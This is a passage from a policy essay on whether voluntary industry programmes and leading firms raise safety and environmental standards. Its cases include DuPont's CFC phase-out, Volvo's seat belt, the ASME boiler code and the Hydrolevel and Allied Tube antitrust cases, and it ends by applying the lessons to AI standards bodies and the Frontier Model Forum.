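Early joiners may therefore have improved because they wanted to lead, or because they were conspicuous, which may also be why they joined first. Under either explanation, a small, obscure competitor has little reason to do more than sign, which is a problem for a leader hoping to start a race to the top.

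### Ski resorts with no standard to meet

The National Ski Areas Association founded Sustainable Slopes in 2000. Its charter had no specific performance standards, no outside oversight and no sanctions, according to High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*. In *Is Greener Whiter?* (2004), Rivera and De Leon used a scorecard compiled by conservation groups to compare western ski areas that were members with those that were not. They found that members were more likely to score poorly.

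The people who wrote the scorecard were not neutral. One of them told Trellis that many resorts had a "develop at all costs" philosophy. They did try to rely on records instead of resorts' own claims, and sometimes filed freedom of information requests to get them. The result suggests that the program attracted resorts that needed the reputation it offered. It does not show that joining made any resort worse, because a resort that planned to expand could have had both a low score and a strong wish for a better reputation.

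*Is Greener Whiter Yet?* (2006), a follow-up by Rivera, de Leon and Koerber, covered the program's first five years. Members did no better than non-members overall, or on pollution, wildlife or managing expansion. They did better only on conserving natural resources, which includes saving water and energy. Such savings also lower a resort's bills, much as preventing accidents saved chemical companies money.

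The program has since grown to more than 200 ski areas. NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes* page offers participants badges and grants, and invites other ski areas to join their peers "as a leader in sustainability". If every company that signs can call itself a leader, customers can't use the label to tell which ones have done more.

### Does an outside certificate make the difference?

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its effects on the environment. The organization sets its own goals. As in Responsible Care's audits, an outside auditor checks the management system, not how much the organization pollutes.

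In two 2005 studies of more than 3,000 American plants covered by the Clean Air Act, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that plants certified under ISO 14001 complied better with the law and reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after allowing for the kinds of plant that chose to join. Compulsory certification in Responsible Care, by contrast, had no detectable effect on emissions. One possible reason is that managers who choose to pay for an audit intend to use it, while those whose trade association requires one may only want to pass. If so, a certificate would lose some of its value as a market leader persuaded reluctant companies to get one.

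Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified firms in China and found that they chose how far to comply with the standards. Each firm's choice depended on its own abilities, what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored it and whether the firm expected them to punish violations. All the firms had passed an audit, so a buyer could not tell from the certificate alone which ones followed the standard every day.

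*ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance*, a meta-analysis by Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues (2020), describes earlier findings on ISO 14001 and its European counterpart, EMAS, as scattered and inconclusive. Potoski and Prakash's results are therefore good evidence that certification can help, but not that it usually helps.

### When do companies keep a promise to police themselves?

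*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) looked at American plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to find and correct their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and also if the plants had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

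These two findings can both be true, even though surveillance matters partly because it can lead to punishment. A company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty gets what it wanted as soon as the regulator accepts the promise, while a company that volunteers under regular inspection stays under pressure afterward. Surveillance of competitors may also help by reassuring a careful company that others cannot save money by cheating.

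Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Their conduct determines how low the industry's standards are in practice. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on companies' good intentions where they exist, but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

### Which features go with real change?

| | Target for each member | Data on results | Outside check | Penalty | Did members do better than non-members? |
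|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Challenge | Chosen by the member | Compulsory emissions reports | Government review of members' reports | None | Early joiners probably, late joiners apparently not |
| 33/50 | None, only a national goal | Compulsory emissions reports | None | None | Disputed, with the best case for large polluters |
| Sustainable Slopes | None | Scorecard by conservation groups | None | None | Mostly not |
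| ISO 14001 | Chosen by the member | Publication not required | Independent auditor | Loss of the certificate | Yes in some studies, not reliably |

None of the four programs both set each member a demanding target and punished those that missed it. Their weak results show that these fairly undemanding programs did not reliably change conduct, but they don't show that voluntary programs always fail. INPO was far more demanding, but it has no comparison group.

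Publishing data on plants' pollution may itself reduce that pollution. Plants inside and outside 33/50 both cut their releases sharply after the government began publishing the figures, and Vidovic and Khanna think publication may explain part of the fall. If it does, the compulsory disclosure law may have achieved more than the later voluntary program. Data that companies report voluntarily is less useful. Research on the Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry, cited by Vidovic and Khanna, found that companies reported selectively and that the reductions they claimed may have been greenwash.

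Outside pressure on the individual company is the factor most consistently associated with real change. It was strongest on the utilities that joined Climate Challenge early, the big polluters in 33/50, the Chinese firms whose customers checked up on them, and the plants that regulators inspected often. However, companies under that much pressure might have improved without joining.

The pattern also rests on only a few programs, nearly all American and environmental, that differ in many ways. Pooling more programs should help, and Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programs to examine whether stricter rules produce better results. They regard the earlier research as inconclusive, partly because most studies looked at one program and so could not compare designs.

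As a remedy, Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest offering several levels of membership based on performance, which a leader could build into a program from the start. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, works this way. Late joiners could still sign up at the lowest level, but they could not claim the reputation of the top companies without matching what those companies had done. Someone other than the members would have to measure the results, and the top level would have to stay hard to reach as more companies sought it.

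## When has one company's decision raised the standard for its whole industry?

People who believe in leadership by example usually cite single companies rather than trade associations or government pledges. For example, DuPont gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and Volvo let its competitors copy its seat belt. Both stories are broadly true, but the people who tell them usually leave out how many rivals followed before a law compelled them, and what the leader stood to gain from the law.

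### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and clean circuit boards. In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of America's capacity to make them and nearly a quarter of the world's. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, but it resisted controls for more than a decade. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont urged Congress to wait two or three years for better science, warned about lost jobs, and in 1980 helped to organize an alliance of producers and users against further regulation.

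Johnson Wax, a buyer of CFCs rather than a producer, was the first large company to act. In 1975 it announced that it would stop using them in its aerosols. Other big consumer brands followed at little cost, since a pump spray needs no propellant, and this put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States then banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Most European governments did not, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market. DuPont then had a strong reason to want any further rule to cover its foreign competitors, and it later argued in a position statement that only cooperation among countries would be effective.

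In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists found that rising CFC production would significantly deplete ozone under almost every scenario they tested. That September DuPont endorsed an international limit, which broke the industry's united opposition. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by about the end of the 1990s.

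DuPont was ahead of other producers at this point but behind the regulators. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to eliminate CFCs within ten years, whereas DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts, according to *Du Pont*, a critical Greenpeace case study. On 15 March, NASA's Ozone Trends Panel, which included a DuPont scientist, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

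### Why did DuPont change its position?

Maxwell and Briscoe attribute much of DuPont's decision to profit. The two most common CFCs had earned little since the aerosol ban left American factories with too much capacity. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. Customers would not buy substitutes while CFCs were available, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. Refrigerator manufacturers could absorb the higher price. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price would add only $18. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* later quoted a DuPont manager as saying that in his industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

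DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. One testified to Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. That could be true, because the company had already estimated in 1986 what substitutes might be worth. The panel's findings explain the timing of the decision, but Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that they neither settled the scientific question nor required any particular policy, and most industries that used CFCs kept defending the existing limits.

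Profit alone can't explain why DuPont came to support regulation of CFCs. The company had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, when its margins on CFCs were already thin, yet it stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because regulation seemed unlikely. By 1986 the ozone hole had changed the politics, and the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, since a company whose own scientists had confirmed the danger would have been hard to defend in court, but it isn't part of Maxwell and Briscoe's account. Science probably made regulation likely, and DuPont's position in substitutes made supporting it more attractive than fighting it.

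### Who followed DuPont?

Within weeks of DuPont's decision, fifteen makers of foam food containers pledged to stop using CFCs by the end of 1988, whereas DuPont had given no timetable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, endorsed an eventual phase-out that December. In April 1989, Hoechst and Solvay, the only other German producer, set 1995 as the date.

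Falkner credits DuPont's announcement with shifting the debate from reducing CFCs to eliminating them. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. But campaigners and a parliamentary commission were also pressing Hoechst, which had little to lose because CFCs made up only 0.5% of its turnover.

Hoechst was soon ahead of DuPont in phasing out CFCs. In January 1990, DuPont testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. In October 1991, after new measurements of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop by 1996 (*Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). It also lobbied to keep selling HCFCs, substitutes that damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do. The 1992 agreement allowed some uses of HCFCs until 2030.

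DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics manufacturers, who bought its most profitable remaining CFC, switched to water-based cleaning or to circuit boards that needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the remaining CFCs and limited HCFCs. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, was still seeking the government's help and wanted the EPA to promote its newest coolants and hold off more environmentally friendly ones.

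### Did the leader or the treaty produce the substitutes?

In 1988, DuPont's pledge was closer to a promise that the world could manage without CFCs than to a demonstration, which is how Lyon's article in Regulation presents it. Company officials said that alternatives for the main uses, chiefly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Grist (2011), drawing on the historian Ted Parson, also says that economically viable substitutes did not exist when governments agreed to the rules, contrary to common belief.

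*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested that belief by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. It compared these counts with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Relative to that group, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400% after the treaty, and articles by about 500%. A more cautious method, which uses a weighted mix of the other chemicals as the comparison, gave increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

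Patents rose gradually after the treaty created a market, which is evidence against European producers' suspicion that DuPont had been hiding a breakthrough. If it had been, patents should have jumped immediately, because any delay would have let a competitor file first. The increase was no larger for substitutes used in consumer products than for other substitutes, so consumer pressure does not explain it either.

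The study can't fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of DuPont's pledge, because the rise in patents became statistically significant in 1989, after both. But the pledge relied on the treaty, which restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, making it harder for a cheap producer abroad to take the market. Dugoua thinks a modest but binding rule led companies to invent, which made the next rule cheaper to accept. On this account, DuPont contributed most when it stopped blocking the treaty and made a complete phase-out seem possible.

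### Volvo's free seat belt

Anthropic's founders compared safety features to seat belts, and Volvo was the obvious precedent. In 1959 it introduced a three-point belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and it let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Two Americans had patented a three-point belt in 1955, but Bohlin's version joined the lap and shoulder straps at a single point beside the hip, so a driver could fasten it with one hand.

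Free access to Bohlin's design did not put the belt into most cars. Several U.S. states began to require lap belts in new cars in the early 1960s, and a federal standard required shoulder belts in the front seats from 1968. Many American cars still had a separate shoulder strap, which was awkward to use, until a federal rule required a combined belt in 1974 models. By then, rivals had been free to copy the design for about 14 years.

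Fitting belts in cars also didn't ensure that people wore them. The Australian state of Victoria required drivers to wear them in 1970, but no American state did so until New York in 1984. In 1983 only about 14% of Americans in front seats wore a belt, compared with about 90% now.

Conditions for copying the seat belt were unusually good. It protects the person who buys it, unlike many safeguards on AI models. It works in any car, and competitors paid no licence fee for this design. Even so, laws were responsible for most of its adoption.

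Volvo gained a reputation for safety that it still uses in its advertising, though it is hard to say how much of that reputation came from sharing its seat belt patent. Sharing the patent probably made seat belt laws easier to pass, because a government could require the belt without making every other manufacturer pay Volvo.

### Unocal's patented gasoline

California's air regulator wrote its gasoline standard without knowing that other refiners might have to pay Unocal to meet it. After the regulator adopted the standard in November 1991, Unocal amended its undisclosed patent application to match the standard more closely, and received the patent in 1994. When Unocal announced its claim, other refiners had only about 18 months before they had to sell the new gasoline. They sued to invalidate the patent and lost.

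In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Unocal of concealing its plans so that the regulator would write the standard around Unocal's patent. Puller notes that an initial ruling dismissed the complaint under a doctrine that protects companies from antitrust liability for what they say while lobbying. But the FTC's commissioners reinstated the complaint in 2004, and in 2005, when Chevron bought Unocal, the two companies agreed to stop enforcing the patents.

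Unocal helped raise its industry's standard quickly. The regulator adopted the rule only five months after Unocal's presentation, and every refiner that sold gasoline in California had to comply. But refiners followed the law rather than Unocal's example, and Unocal's secrecy about its patent gave other regulators a reason to distrust companies that bring them helpful research. An AI developer that wants governments to require its testing methods could avoid this suspicion by disclosing any patents on them at the start, or by giving them up as Volvo did.

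### Whirlpool and efficient refrigerators

Whirlpool invested heavily in more efficient designs and then pressed the government to tighten the household appliance efficiency standards Congress had passed in 1987. To meet the level already set for 1990, manufacturers would have to redesign about 59% of their 1988 models, according to their trade association (*Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1988).

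A vice president of Maytag complained that its competitor Whirlpool believed it could use regulation "to their competitive advantage". Maytag had its own reason to say so, but the complaint is consistent with the model of raising rivals' costs. When officials at the Department of Energy considered standards for very efficient refrigerators in 1998, they worried that requiring the level the most efficient company had reached might hurt weaker competitors enough to raise antitrust concerns. The regulator in Puller's simulations eased its standard for the same reason.

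### Peugeot's diesel filter

Peugeot Citroën, a French carmaker, provides better evidence that rivals will sometimes follow before a law makes them. Diesel exhaust contains fine particles that damage the lungs. In May 2000 the company introduced a diesel car with a particle filter as standard equipment, after 18 months of work that cost €66 million. Ng, in *Deriving Competitive Advantage from Environmental Regulations*, traces what happened next:

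- Peugeot gave a car to Germany's environmental agency and automobile club for testing. Over 80,000 kilometres it emitted 25 times less particulate matter than the European limit due in 2005.
- In November 2002 an alliance of health insurers, environmentalists and children's groups began to shame German carmakers that offered no filter. They projected the words "Diesel Causes Cancer" onto Volkswagen's headquarters.
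- In 2003 Fiat, Ford, Toyota, Renault and Opel promised filters on some of their models. Volkswagen, BMW and Mercedes refused at first, and their trade association questioned the filter's durability and fought a proposed tax break for cars that had one.
- By that summer the German companies had announced filters as an option on 2004 models. They later promised the government that all their diesel cars would have them by 2009.

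Peugeot needed to protect its market, because it sold many small and medium diesel cars and public concern about exhaust threatened their popularity. Peugeot's share of German car sales grew from 4.5% in 2000 to 5.8% in 2003. But it was also introducing popular new models, so the filter may not explain much of the growth.

Peugeot's rivals followed partly because of pressure from campaigners, who could now ask why Volkswagen could not do what another company was already doing. The agency's tests made that comparison hard to dismiss. Carmakers also expected European limits to tighten eventually. The filter may have hastened those limits, since the European Commission suggested in 2005 that governments base tax breaks on an emissions level that only cars with filters could reach.

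### Companies that ask for rules against their own products

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide. Syngenta had once held the patent on it and been its only seller. In *For Safety or Profit?*, Perlman (2019) argues that companies usually have a commercial purpose when they request such bans. Once a patent expires, other companies can sell the product more cheaply. If a regulator then bans it, customers have to switch, often to a newer product that the inventor still has under patent.

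The inventor can influence the regulator's decision because it usually knows more about the old product's risks. It can hand over damaging evidence that it had no reason to volunteer while the product was profitable. Under precautionary rules, which treat a lack of evidence as a reason to restrict a product, it can get the same result by declining to pay for new safety studies.

Perlman studied whether companies' financial interests influence American limits on pesticide residue in food. According to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), she examined changes to the limits from 1996 to 2015, companies' requests for changes, and testimony to Congress. After she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, companies' financial interests still explained a significant part of the changes. Companies asked for stricter limits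 on their own less profitable products. In later work, she found that they also asked for looser limits on products still under patent, while farm groups were no more likely to seek stricter limits on the older pesticides. The testimony showed that innovative companies had lobbied for a system that made old products easier to remove.

The same behaviour seems to be rare, or at least less successful, among drug companies. Winslett (2024), in *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk*, reviews the book that grew out of this research. The book examines about 200 requests since 2000 for the Food and Drug Administration to decide whether a company had withdrawn a drug for safety or effectiveness reasons. In nine of them, a company behaved as the theory predicts, and in three of those nine it got the decision it wanted. Winslett also thinks the book does too little to test rival explanations.

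One such explanation is that old pesticides are more dangerous in ways the data don't show. Perlman could adjust only for recorded hazards, but her theory assumes that companies know about unrecorded ones, so some of their requests could be justified. The difference between companies and farm groups suggests this isn't the full explanation, though farmers may know less about the risks.

A company's request for regulation can be both self-interested and correct. DuPont's patents on CFCs had expired by the late 1940s, and its support for a ban fits Perlman's pattern closely, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Regulators can't tell from a company's motives whether the danger it reports is real, so they need independent evidence. The same would apply if a frontier AI developer asked for strict rules on older or freely available models that compete with its newest one.

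### How far do famous successes mislead?

These companies are famous, at least among people who study regulation, because their industries changed. Ng chose two cases from companies that had adopted cleaner technology early, Peugeot and the oil company BP, which introduced low-sulphur diesel. Both technologies had influenced regulation and spread through their industries. Such cases can show how a leader succeeds, but not how often. If 100 companies adopted a costly safeguard and campaigned for a rule requiring it, and only five succeeded, a book about those five would make the strategy look reliable.

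Failures are easy to find. Chrysler supported a stricter fuel economy standard in the 1980s, after it had stopped making many of its large cars, but the standard stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon. No invited company copied Dow's project with environmentalists. The climate bill that Alcoa supported failed. Even the ozone treaty worked less well for the pesticide methyl bromide, whose American producers and users opposed a ban and won exemptions. Lists of exemplary companies tend to omit those that later gave up their lead.

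The companies that raised their industry's standard had some advantages that a safety-minded AI company may lack. Officials could set limits in tons of CFCs, grams of soot or kilowatt-hours, and anyone with the right instruments could check compliance. Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities were inconclusive, so they gave governments no comparable measure. DuPont, Whirlpool and Unocal also had technology, or a head start on it, that a strict rule would make more valuable.

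These cases are famous successes, so they should exaggerate the power of example. Even so, voluntary imitation went furthest where a substitute was cheap, as with aerosol sprays, or where campaigners singled out the companies that held back, as with diesel filters. Elsewhere, most rivals waited for a rule. The cases are therefore stronger evidence for the importance of law than a list of success stories would normally be. But they may also understate voluntary imitation, because a new law leaves hearings, lawsuits and votes for historians to study, while a company that quietly copies a competitor's good practice may leave no public record.

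## Do standards bodies spread the best practice or the dominant firm's practice?

Competitors could copy Volvo's seat belt by looking at one, but most safety practices need a written description that competitors can follow and inspectors can check. In many industries a private standards body writes this description, and governments often turn it into law. A careful company can therefore use a standards body to spread a good practice, but a dominant company can also use one to keep a competitor's product off the market.

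### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American organization, publishes the National Electrical Code, which sets rules for wiring buildings. In the 1980s its members included manufacturers, insurers, unions, firefighters and government officials. A company that wanted to change the code submitted a proposal, which went to a panel of specialists. Members at the annual meeting then accepted or rejected it by a simple majority, and the losing side could appeal to the board of directors. Many other bodies also publish drafts for comment and aim for consensus, which usually means that the committee has dealt with objections and reached broad agreement, though not unanimity.

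The association's code was not binding on its own, but many state and local governments routinely copied it into law. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1988 that testing laboratories normally would not certify a product that failed to meet the code, many insurers would not cover buildings that departed from it, and many contractors and distributors would not handle a product it left out. Large customers can also write a standard into their contracts, and courts often treat compliance as evidence that a company took reasonable care. A manufacturer whose product is left out of a standard can therefore lose most of its customers before any government makes the standard law.

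### Who wrote the boiler code?

In 1880, exploding steam boilers killed 259 people in the United States and injured 555, according to a count from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company that Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* published the next year. Hartford had to pay when a boiler it insured exploded, so it wanted better boilers. It drew up standards for building them in 1888, and the boilermakers' trade association adopted these a year later, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

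Boiler disasters continued, partly because a standard for building boilers does not control how people run them. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes how many owners raised the pressure to get more work out of their boilers. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The state then set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908 (ASME, *Engineering History*). Ohio passed its own boiler law after a 1910 explosion in Canton killed 15 to 17 people, according to Farm Collector.

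Separate state rules were a nuisance for manufacturers that sold across the country. Brennan quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it, one for each set of rules it met. In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a national code, which was first published in 1915. Meier was also president of a boiler company, so he probably had a commercial interest in uniformity as well as safety. But he did not simply write down his own company's practice. ASME says the code committee's chairman was an engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board. Brennan lists seven other members, including two boilermakers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors.

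### Who enforced it?

States and insurers enforced the boiler code, so the boilermakers never had to punish one another. In 1916 ASME formed a committee solely of representatives from states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to, according to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*. Three years later Ohio's chief boiler inspector and six of his counterparts founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to apply one code with one set of qualified inspectors. By the early 2000s, 49 states and every Canadian province had written parts of the code into law, ASME reports.

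Many of the inspectors worked for insurers. In Massachusetts, draft rules in the Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR* (2017) still define an authorized inspector as an insurance company's employee who holds a state certificate and a National Board commission. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (c. 1916) reports that insurers spent roughly half of their premium income on inspection, because skimping on it led to larger losses from explosions. In ten years, inspectors had found 1.69 million defects, about 11% of them dangerous.

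Unlike the auditors in Responsible Care, these inspectors examined the equipment itself, and their employers lost money if they missed a crack.

### Did the code make boilers safer?

Deaths fell from 259 in 1880 to 14 in 2000, even though the country's population grew more than fivefold. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* reports the National Board's figures for 2000 as seven deaths attributed to burner failure, one to faulty design or fabrication, and six unexplained. The two counts come from different organizations with different methods, and the later one also covers pressure vessels other than boilers, but no plausible difference in counting would explain so large a drop.

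Boiler explosions also fell for reasons other than the code. Manufacturers had replaced wrought iron with steel before 1900, and electric motors later took over much of the work that steam engines had done in factories. The history of steamboats shows how easy it is to credit a rule with progress that was already under way. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* finds that a federal law of 1852 sharply reduced explosions on western rivers, but that steamboat boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the start. The government's research on boilers may have helped more than its rules.

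Railway locomotives offer some evidence that binding rules helped. Locomotive boilers exploded often, and most were uninsured. Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions within a few years of federal rules on boiler design, construction and inspection, though he had only a year or two of figures. States adopted the ASME code at different times, so comparing early adopters with late ones would be a better test of the code itself.

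### Hydrolevel: a competitor on the committee

A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, so the ASME code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too far. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 it lost an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to a newer company, Hydrolevel, whose device waited briefly before cutting off the fuel so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake.

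The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes M&M's response. One of its vice presidents, John James, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied with the code. James and Hardin worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. He classed it as unofficial, so the rest of the subcommittee did not have to see it, and an ASME employee signed it without checking its accuracy.

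The reply warned that with a delay, the water might fall to a dangerous level before the fuel stopped. The warning was poor engineering, because mounting the device higher could solve the problem. But M&M's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. A state that had adopted the code might take such a reply seriously. The Maine Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels* (1957), for instance, proposed that state rules follow ASME's interpretations as well as the code.

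ASME's own checks failed repeatedly. When Hydrolevel complained in 1972, the committee conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. ASME investigated after a newspaper reported the dispute in 1974. It did not discover that James had helped write the original letter, and it commended him for being forthright. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time Hydrolevel's lawsuit came to trial, the company had sold all its other assets for salvage value.

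The conduct went beyond a single lapse by two men. In 1973 an M&M executive recommended keeping James on because of his skill in getting code-writers to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and said it had helped M&M reach a market share above 70%. He may have exaggerated to help a colleague, but he evidently expected his employer to approve.

Hardin was an executive at Hartford, the insurer that had written the first boiler standards. Hartford had once been a good source of standards because it lost money when boilers exploded and did not sell boilers itself. By 1971 the conglomerate ITT owned a controlling interest in Hartford, and within the year it bought M&M too. The Court did not find that this shared ownership was Hardin's motive, but anyone relying on an insurer as an independent check would want to know who owns it.

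Six of the nine justices ruled against ASME. Five held that a standards body is liable for what its officials do with its apparent authority, even if it neither knew about the scheme nor gained from it. They reasoned that if ignorance were a defence, ASME would do best by supervising its volunteers as little as possible. The dissenters thought this unfair to a nonprofit that answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. M&M and Hartford had settled for $725,000 and $75,000. The trial court ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million, which an appeals court found excessive and sent back for recalculation. After the dispute, ASME began to publish every written question about its codes and its answer, and it corrected some of the answers as a result.

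### Allied Tube: winning the vote

The pipes that carry electrical wires through walls, called conduit, were nearly all steel until 1980. That year, a manufacturer began to sell a plastic version and asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve it in the electrical code. A specialist panel agreed, which left the final decision to the association's annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. They spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and travel. Allied supplied 155 of the recruits, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told them where to sit and when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted as planned, it would have passed by more than two to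 one without them.

The steel companies may have had a point about safety, since there were scientific grounds to fear that burning plastic conduit would release toxic fumes in a tall building. The jury accepted that Allied partly believed this, and that it had broken none of the association's rules. But the jury found that Allied had subverted the process and awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which the law triples. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in its 1987 code.

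Allied argued that it was really lobbying, because governments would copy whatever the association decided. American law lets competitors lobby the government together even if they want to harm a rival. By seven votes to two, the Court refused to extend this protection to the private vote. The dissenters complained that lower courts would struggle to apply the distinction. Together the two cases leave companies in roughly this position:

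| What companies do | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Present accurate scientific evidence to an impartial standards committee | Allowed |
| Jointly lobby a government to restrict a competitor's product | Protected, even if they want to harm the competitor |
| Interpret a standard in good faith, on reasonable safety grounds | *Hydrolevel* left this open |
| Use a committee post to condemn a competitor's product | They and the standards body may both be liable |
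| Fill a private vote with people who share their financial interest | No protection, even if they obey the body's rules |

These rules protect a competitor with a good product, but they don't guarantee that the standards body will choose the best practice. A dominant company can still win the argument by sending more experts to more meetings than anyone else.

### Why competitors can write a rule but can't easily enforce it

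Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, as illegal whatever the justification. They usually judge safety standards more leniently, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But in *Allied Tube* the Supreme Court noted that competitors who jointly enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than those who only agree on one. It cited a 1961 case in which a maker of gas heaters alleged that an industry association had denied it a seal of approval and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to its customers.

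AI developers can therefore agree, with fairly little legal risk, on a good test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They would take a much larger legal risk if they also persuaded cloud companies to deny computing power to any developer that skipped the test. The same problem limited Responsible Care, whose strongest penalty was expulsion. A strong safety reason might persuade a court to allow a tougher penalty, but a company that guesses wrong can owe triple damages. Companies that would rather not be policed can also use the legal risk as an excuse.

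A joint promise to delay powerful models is riskier still, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output. A delay intended to bring about regulation closely matches an example in *Allied Tube*, where the Court refused to accept that competitors may restrict output or boycott someone merely because they want to spur legislation. The developers could instead jointly ask Congress to impose the delay on everyone. American competition law thus gives a safety-minded leader another reason to seek a law if it wants penalties for companies that don't follow its example.

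### Who writes the standards for AI?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, leaves much of its technical detail to standards. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organizations, is writing the standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching requirements. Employees of AI companies can help draft these standards, which have nearly the force of law.

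Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the committee's members in early 2025 and found that just over half came from companies or consultancies. This gives companies an opportunity for influence but doesn't show that anyone has abused it, and standards committees need industry members, as the boiler committee needed boilermakers. To show that a dominant company's practice had prevailed, a researcher would have to compare drafts, comments and votes. The *Hydrolevel* lawsuit produced similar evidence by revealing who had written the letter and the reply.

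Delay is easier to document. The committee missed its 2025 deadline, and that November the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Slow progress can come from honest disagreement over a new technology, but it also benefits any company that wants the law to take effect later. The committee's work mostly concerns particular uses of AI, and the EU relies on a separate code of practice for catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

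ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organization manages its AI systems. As with ISO 14001, auditors check procedures, not results, so a certificate can't show that a particular model is safe to release.

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. State laws have begun to give such documents legal weight. Texas offers a defence to some companies that follow NIST's framework, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they take account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

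The third category gives the Frontier Model Forum a possible way to shape the law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry group in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes reports on topics such as testing models for dangerous abilities and writing frontier safety frameworks. A leader can use the Forum to share what it has learned, and the members know the technology better than almost anyone. But the Forum belongs to the developers, whereas the boiler committee also included an insurer's engineer and two professors. If officials treat the Forum's reports as the industry consensus, the largest developers will have written the standard used to judge their own conduct. A group that works by agreement may also adopt only what its least willing member will accept.

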